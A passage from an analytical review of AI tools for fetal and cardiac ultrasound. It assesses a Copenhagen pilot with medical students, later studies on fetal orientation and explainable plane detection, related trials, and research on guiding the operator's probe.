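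5. A test on stored pictures would not have revealed this. Groups should therefore try their models with users early and let the difficulties they see shape the next project.

Step 4 is the weakest. The tablet gave no directions, but it was also slow, so a student who swept the probe quickly would have passed the plane before the tablet reacted. With a much faster model, searching without directions might have worked well enough. The students thought a higher frame rate might help, although they preferred directions. The sessions can't separate the effect of the missing directions from the effect of the delay. A few more scans with the same model on a faster computer would have helped to separate them.

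Step 5 is a general claim about how research should proceed, and a single project can only illustrate it. The Copenhagen researchers' later work offers some evidence of whether the sessions changed their plans.

### Working out which way the fetus is facing

The clearest sign of a new direction is a project that shares several researchers with the original one. In *Determining Fetal Orientations From Blind Sweep Ultrasound Video*, Wiśniewski, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue that plane detectors mainly help once the sonographer has navigated to a plane. Before that, the sonographer has to build a mental picture of how the fetus is lying and keep updating it. The researchers want to give the sonographer a constant on-screen reminder of whether the fetus is head-down or bottom-down (breech) and whether it faces left or right.

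They recorded 13 women in the third trimester with the equipment from the Copenhagen sessions. The sonographer made five straight sweeps up the abdomen, each lasting ten seconds, and then noted the fetus's true position. PCBM estimated the probability that each video frame showed a head. If the fetus is head-down, the head should appear early in an upward sweep, and if it is breech, late. The program compares the rise and fall of PCBM's probability with two templates, where *t* is the position in the sweep and *N* is the number of frames:

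head-down = e^(−t)

breech = e^(t − N)

The method chooses the template with the higher cosine similarity, which measures how closely two curves match in shape regardless of their height. It then takes a vote across the five sweeps. If *t* counts single frames, as the paper's definitions suggest, each template is almost zero except for a few frames at one end. The choice for each sweep then depends mostly on whether PCBM detected more of a head at the very start or the very end.

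The program finds the facing direction from PCBM's outlines of two brain structures, the thalamus and the cavum septi pellucidi. The thalamus lies further back, so an arrow from it to the cavum points towards the face. When only the thalamus is clear, the program takes the direction at right angles to a line joining the tips of the thalamus's crescent shape. It outputs no direction if the outline is too small or irregular.

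PCBM found no head in two of the 13 cases. The program gave the correct presentation in the other 11 and the correct facing direction in nine of those. In the other two, PCBM could not outline the brain structures well enough.

The presentation result is weak evidence, because ten of the 11 fetuses were head-down and a program that always answered "head-down" would have done as well. The facing result is stronger evidence, because someone guessing left or right would get all nine correct only once in 512 attempts. But with only nine cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. Four of the 13 women would also have had an incomplete reminder or none.

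Wiśniewski and colleagues analysed the videos after the scans and left real-time use to future work. Nobody has yet scanned with the reminder on the screen, so it is unknown whether it makes a plane easier to find. It would show a student where the head is likely to be, but not how to tilt the probe once there. Still, the framework worked as its designers hoped in this study. The clinic equipment supplied the data, and the researchers applied an existing model to a problem closer to the one the students had.

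### A trial that kept its original question

The sessions had less influence on the group's main trial. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation (scan-AId)*, the researchers planned to randomise 75 medical students with no training in fetal or abdominal ultrasound to the same three kinds of support. One group would get only the verdict, another would also get explanations and outlines, and the control group would get a poster of the standard planes. One student from each group would scan the same pregnant woman, and the researchers would compare the three weight estimates with an expert's estimate from the previous five days. They would also measure image quality and mental workload.

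The trial has the same ethics reference number as the Copenhagen sessions. Tundra Space's *Scan-AId* says the trial started on February 14, 2024, about a month before Wong and colleagues published their paper. The sessions therefore look like a pilot for a trial the researchers had already designed. The trial compares kinds of feedback on an image to find which works best, and none of its groups receives directions for moving the probe.

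The trial was due to finish in September 2024, but the team does not appear to have published any results. With 25 students in each group and an expert's estimate for comparison, the trial could show whether the tool improves scans, which the eight users' comments cannot show.

A companion study, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Comparative Study of AI Methods for Fetal Diagnostic Accuracy in Ultrasound*, takes another approach to poor scanning. It would use a separate model to predict the fetus's weight from the students' scans in a way that depends less on the operator. If that worked, a beginner might not need to find perfect planes.

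The hospital also registered a trial on measurements of fetal blood flow. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human-AI Collaborative Intelligence for Improving Fetal Flow Management* lists 92 clinicians, half of whom would presumably see AI explanations while judging the quality of Doppler images. The clinicians also choose where on an image to measure the flow, but they work from images someone else acquired, so the trial continues the older line of research on judging images. Biotech Hunter's *Human-AI Collaborative Intelligence for Improving Fetal Flow Management* still lists it as recruiting at Rigshospitalet and Slagelse Hospital, and no results appear to be public.

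Two senior members of the Copenhagen team, Aasa Feragen and Martin Tolsgaard, helped found Prenaital, a company that also started with a product other than guidance. Brixen's *Artificial intelligence detects significantly more high-risk pregnancies* reports that this first product checks the quality of ultrasound examinations and that the next predicts which fetuses are at risk of abnormal growth. Brixen writes that sonographers, midwives and doctors at Rigshospitalet identified the technology they needed most, and their priorities evidently differed from those of the medical students.

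### Bashir and colleagues' larger evaluation

A much larger study of the model appeared in January 2025, but the sessions can't have influenced it much, because the journal received the manuscript on March 3, 2024. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed a modified PCBM with 9,352 stored images, then recorded new growth scans at two Danish hospitals and ran the model on 100 of the recordings. The paper presents the model as a source of real-time feedback, but no clinician used it while scanning.

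For each recording, the model picked the best frame of the head, abdomen and femur. Thirty-six experts compared these frames with the images the clinicians had saved, without knowing which was which. They rated the two as equal 52.6% of the time, preferred the clinician's image 24.5% of the time and the model's 22.8%. They also judged whether each image met the international criteria for a standard plane.

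| Plane | Experts accepting the model's frame, on average | Experts accepting the clinician's image, on average | Model's confidence in experts' images (0 to 1) | Model's confidence in non-experts' images (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femur | 55% | 63% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Abdomen | 40% | 35% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Head | 20% | 23% | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Experts carried out 78 of the 100 scans, yet on average fewer than a quarter of the raters accepted the head image that the clinician had saved. The model searched the entire recording, but raters accepted its choices no more often. Either the raters were very strict or a proper head plane is hard to obtain even for professionals. If the second explanation is right, these recordings make a stronger case for research on acquisition than the students' remarks do, because the recordings come from ordinary examinations by many different people.

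The last two columns suggest another use for the model. It gave consistently higher confidence scores to images from fetal medicine specialists and sonographers than to images from obstetricians and trainees. A hospital could use such scores to see who needs more practice. Bashir and colleagues say they could not have anticipated this possibility from stored images alone. So a team can get new ideas from fresh clinical recordings without showing anyone a live prediction.

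The headline accuracy of 96.3% may overstate how well the model identifies the three target planes. Nearly two-thirds of the development images showed something else, and the model recognised that category perfectly. If the test images had the same mix, its accuracy on the target planes was about 90%. Of the images it labelled as good head planes, only 57% really were. In a live session, a wrong label like that could lead a beginner to stop searching too soon.

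### Do explanations help?

PCBM's designers expected its explanations to be more useful than a verdict alone. In the Copenhagen sessions, one student agreed and another was neutral. Bashir and colleagues asked 46 clinicians from six hospitals to look at 12 images each. The clinicians rated the explanations useful 75.0% of the time. The rate was 80.1% among experts, 77.7% among obstetricians and 66.7% among trainees, the group most similar to the people the tool was meant to teach.

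Clinicians also found the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is a serious drawback for a teaching tool because beginners produce many poor images. A message that the thalamus is missing makes sense to someone who knows where the thalamus should be, but a student lost near the fetus's shoulder needs to know how to get back to the head.

People can rate a tool as useful without performing better with it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured performance directly in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation too. The explanation showed parts of training images that resembled parts of the new image, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others at 30 weeks.

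| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate helped the clinicians a lot, but the further gain of 1.4 days with explanations could have been chance. The clinicians would have done even better by copying the model. Their reactions to the explanations also varied widely. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, though participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve.

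Explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident without increasing their trust in the model. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such a tool in practice than at the start. Some found the explanations confusing, perhaps because they didn't match how the clinicians themselves judged a fetus's age.

With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change. Clinicians also don't normally estimate age by eye. PCBM gives a different kind of explanation from the one tested. An operator can learn what to fix from "the end of the femur is missing", but not from a similar-looking fetus in the training set. Nicolson and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to test PCBM's explanations properly, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

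In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having none (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). This matters for PCBM because two experts who checked its output on 120 images agreed with its explanations in only 74.2% of cases. Students who can't tell which explanations are wrong may lose much of the benefit of the correct ones.

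Researchers rarely check for either effect. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, a 2026 literature survey, found that only 17 of 387 studies had evaluated their explanations in any way beyond displaying them. By that standard, giving two students explanations and two only a verdict was a good design, but it needed many more students.

### Could interviews have found the same problem?

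Four students used the tool while scanning, and three of them asked for directions. That result is almost worthless as a survey, since the true share of such students who would want directions could be from 19% to 99%. Small sessions are better for discovering that a problem exists. There is a 94% chance that at least one of four users will run into a difficulty that affects half of all users, though the chance falls to 34% if it affects only one in ten. The need for directions was probably common enough for such a small test to reveal, but the sessions can't show how it ranks against other needs.

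The group might also have learned about it without building anything. DTU Compute describes how Jakob Ambsdorf, a doctoral student, spent a lot of time in the clinic at Rigshospitalet to find out what staff struggled with. By his account, watching them work led him to conclude that sonographers needed help with image quality more than with diagnosis. He proposed a "lane-assist" that would recommend small changes to the probe's position or the scanner's settings. His conclusion may not be independent of the Copenhagen sessions, because his project had the same leader and worked with the same hospital.

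Six students using a probe said almost at once that they had difficulty finding a plane. Interviews with experienced staff alone could have missed this problem, because people who find planes easily may not think to mention it. A questionnaire about still pictures would be even less likely to reveal it. Bashir and colleagues consulted 46 clinicians about PCBM's feedback, but the clinicians didn't have to find a plane to answer the questions.

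The live sessions also showed how people behaved with this particular tool, which earlier interviews could not have done. The students used the quality checker as a crude detector, sweeping around until it reacted. That behaviour explains why they cared so much about the frame rate, and it shows that a tool can encourage poor scanning technique.

### Others were already working on probe guidance

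The need for guidance was already known before 2024. In a 2020 study, *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices*, software directed 19 first-semester medical students to the right probe position for heart scans and automatically saved the best images. The students took two and a half to four minutes per clip, considerably longer than an expert.

In the same year, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Caption Guidance, a commercial product for heart scans. It guides the operator in moving the probe, shows a quality meter and records good clips automatically. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients after a short course. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.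 The study didn't test whether the resulting diagnoses were correct or whether patients fared better.

A group at Oxford also published a guidance model for fetal ultrasound in 2020. US-GuideNet learned from experts' hand movements to predict where the probe should go next, but it needed a motion sensor on the probe. Men, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the need for the sensor in *Pose-GuideNet*. Their model works out where the current image would lie in a three-dimensional atlas of the fetal head, then calculates the rotation needed to reach a standard plane.

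Men and colleagues tested the model on recorded scans by comparing the rotations it proposed with those the sonographers had made. For one head plane, the model scored 17.33 on their measure, where lower is better. Choosing planes at random scored 19.89, and the best method with a sensor scored 14.79. For a second plane, the model scored 15.47, much closer to the 14.62 achieved with a sensor. They had not yet converted the rotations into instructions for a person's hand.

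The meter that Di Vece and colleagues built shows the distance to a plane but not the direction. When they compared it with recordings of real scans, they found that sonographers tended to freeze the picture near the point where the meter read lowest, though not exactly on it. A low reading also didn't predict how highly experts rated the image. An operator can be in almost the right place and still have a shadow across the thalamus, so a good guidance system would need to check landmarks too. PCBM already does this, so the Copenhagen group's work on recognition is still useful.

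The most recent system, described in *Ultrasound Operator Guidance Using World Modeling and Retrieval Based Action Planning* (2026), guides operators as they scan the carotid artery in the neck. The software searches a library of earlier scans to predict what the operator would see after each possible movement, and plans several movements ahead. It runs in real time on an ordinary processor, so a computer like the Copenhagen mini PC might be able to handle it. It has been tested live, but only by one operator on three healthy volunteers. The researchers point out that a person can't carry out an instruction exactly, and that explaining the next movement clearly is a problem in itself.

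Guidance for fetal scans is still far behind guidance for hearts. Alison Noble, one of the researchers behind Pose-GuideNet, told AuntMinnie's *AIUM* in 2026 that ultrasound guidance is "still very much in the research area". The Copenhagen group doesn't appear to have published a system that gives directions, more than two years after its students asked for one. Acquisition was already a known problem, and the Copenhagen sessions at most persuaded one group to take it more seriously.

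### The lesson depends on the user and the task

The students' request also doesn't prove that directions would help them. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality* tested software that labels parts of the heart, grades the image and recommends improvements during the scan. Ten experienced residents got better images with it, but 14 novices with 20 minutes of training did not. Perhaps the novices couldn't yet turn a recommendation into the right hand movement, or perhaps the study was too small to detect a real benefit.

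The same hospital programme tried a tool much more like the Copenhagen one on a view of the upper right abdomen. It labelled the organs and graded the picture but gave no directions. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit* found no immediate gain from using it. This fits the Copenhagen students' experience that grading a picture doesn't show anyone how to find the right view.

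Other trials are more favourable to guidance. A 2026 review, *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, reports that novices in randomised trials of heart scanning worked faster or got better images with software guidance. Experienced operators may benefit too. In *Real-time guidance by deep learning of experienced operators*, a study of 88 patients, sonographers produced more consistent heart views when software guided them. Differences in the software, the training and the difficulty of the view probably explain the disagreement between these studies as much as differences in the users do.

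Automatic recording may matter as much as directions. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* describes a trial of HeartFocus, software that guides beginners through a heart scan. Cardiologists accepted 99.7% of the clips that the software recorded automatically but only 40.5% of those that beginners recorded themselves. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the software records only views it has already rated as good, and beginners probably pressed the button in the harder cases. Still, the software can save a good view that a beginner passes through briefly and may not recognise in time.

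The London trial by Day and colleagues showed that professionals can work faster when plane detection comes with automatic saving, even without guidance. In Copenhagen, the obstetrician collected screenshots during the scan and sorted them afterwards, which hinted at the same benefit. A group that had tested PCBM only on obstetricians might have decided to build an automatic image collector. Wong and colleagues watched medical students and concluded that ultrasound needs better navigation. Each conclusion is reasonable for the users it was based on, so a team should choose its first users from the group that will eventually use the tool.

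For some purposes, the best solution to a navigation problem is to remove the need to navigate. A team led by Jeffrey Stringer gave untrained users a cheap device that estimates a fetus's age from blind sweeps, so they never had to find a standard plane. The study enrolled 400 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Enabled Device Allows Novices to Accurately Estimate Gestational Age*. AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging* reports that between 14 and 27 weeks of pregnancy, the beginners were as accurate as qualified sonographers using expensive machines. This approach suits a single measurement like age better than a search for malformations, which requires a clear view of each organ.

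Before spending years on a guidance model, a group could test the idea with the Copenhagen equipment and no new AI. An experienced sonographer would watch the live video and send arrows to the student's tablet by hand. If students still couldn't find the femur, a model that imitated the sonographer would be unlikely to help them, and the group could look for another solution. If the arrows worked, the researchers could add deliberate mistakes to learn how accurate the model would have to be.
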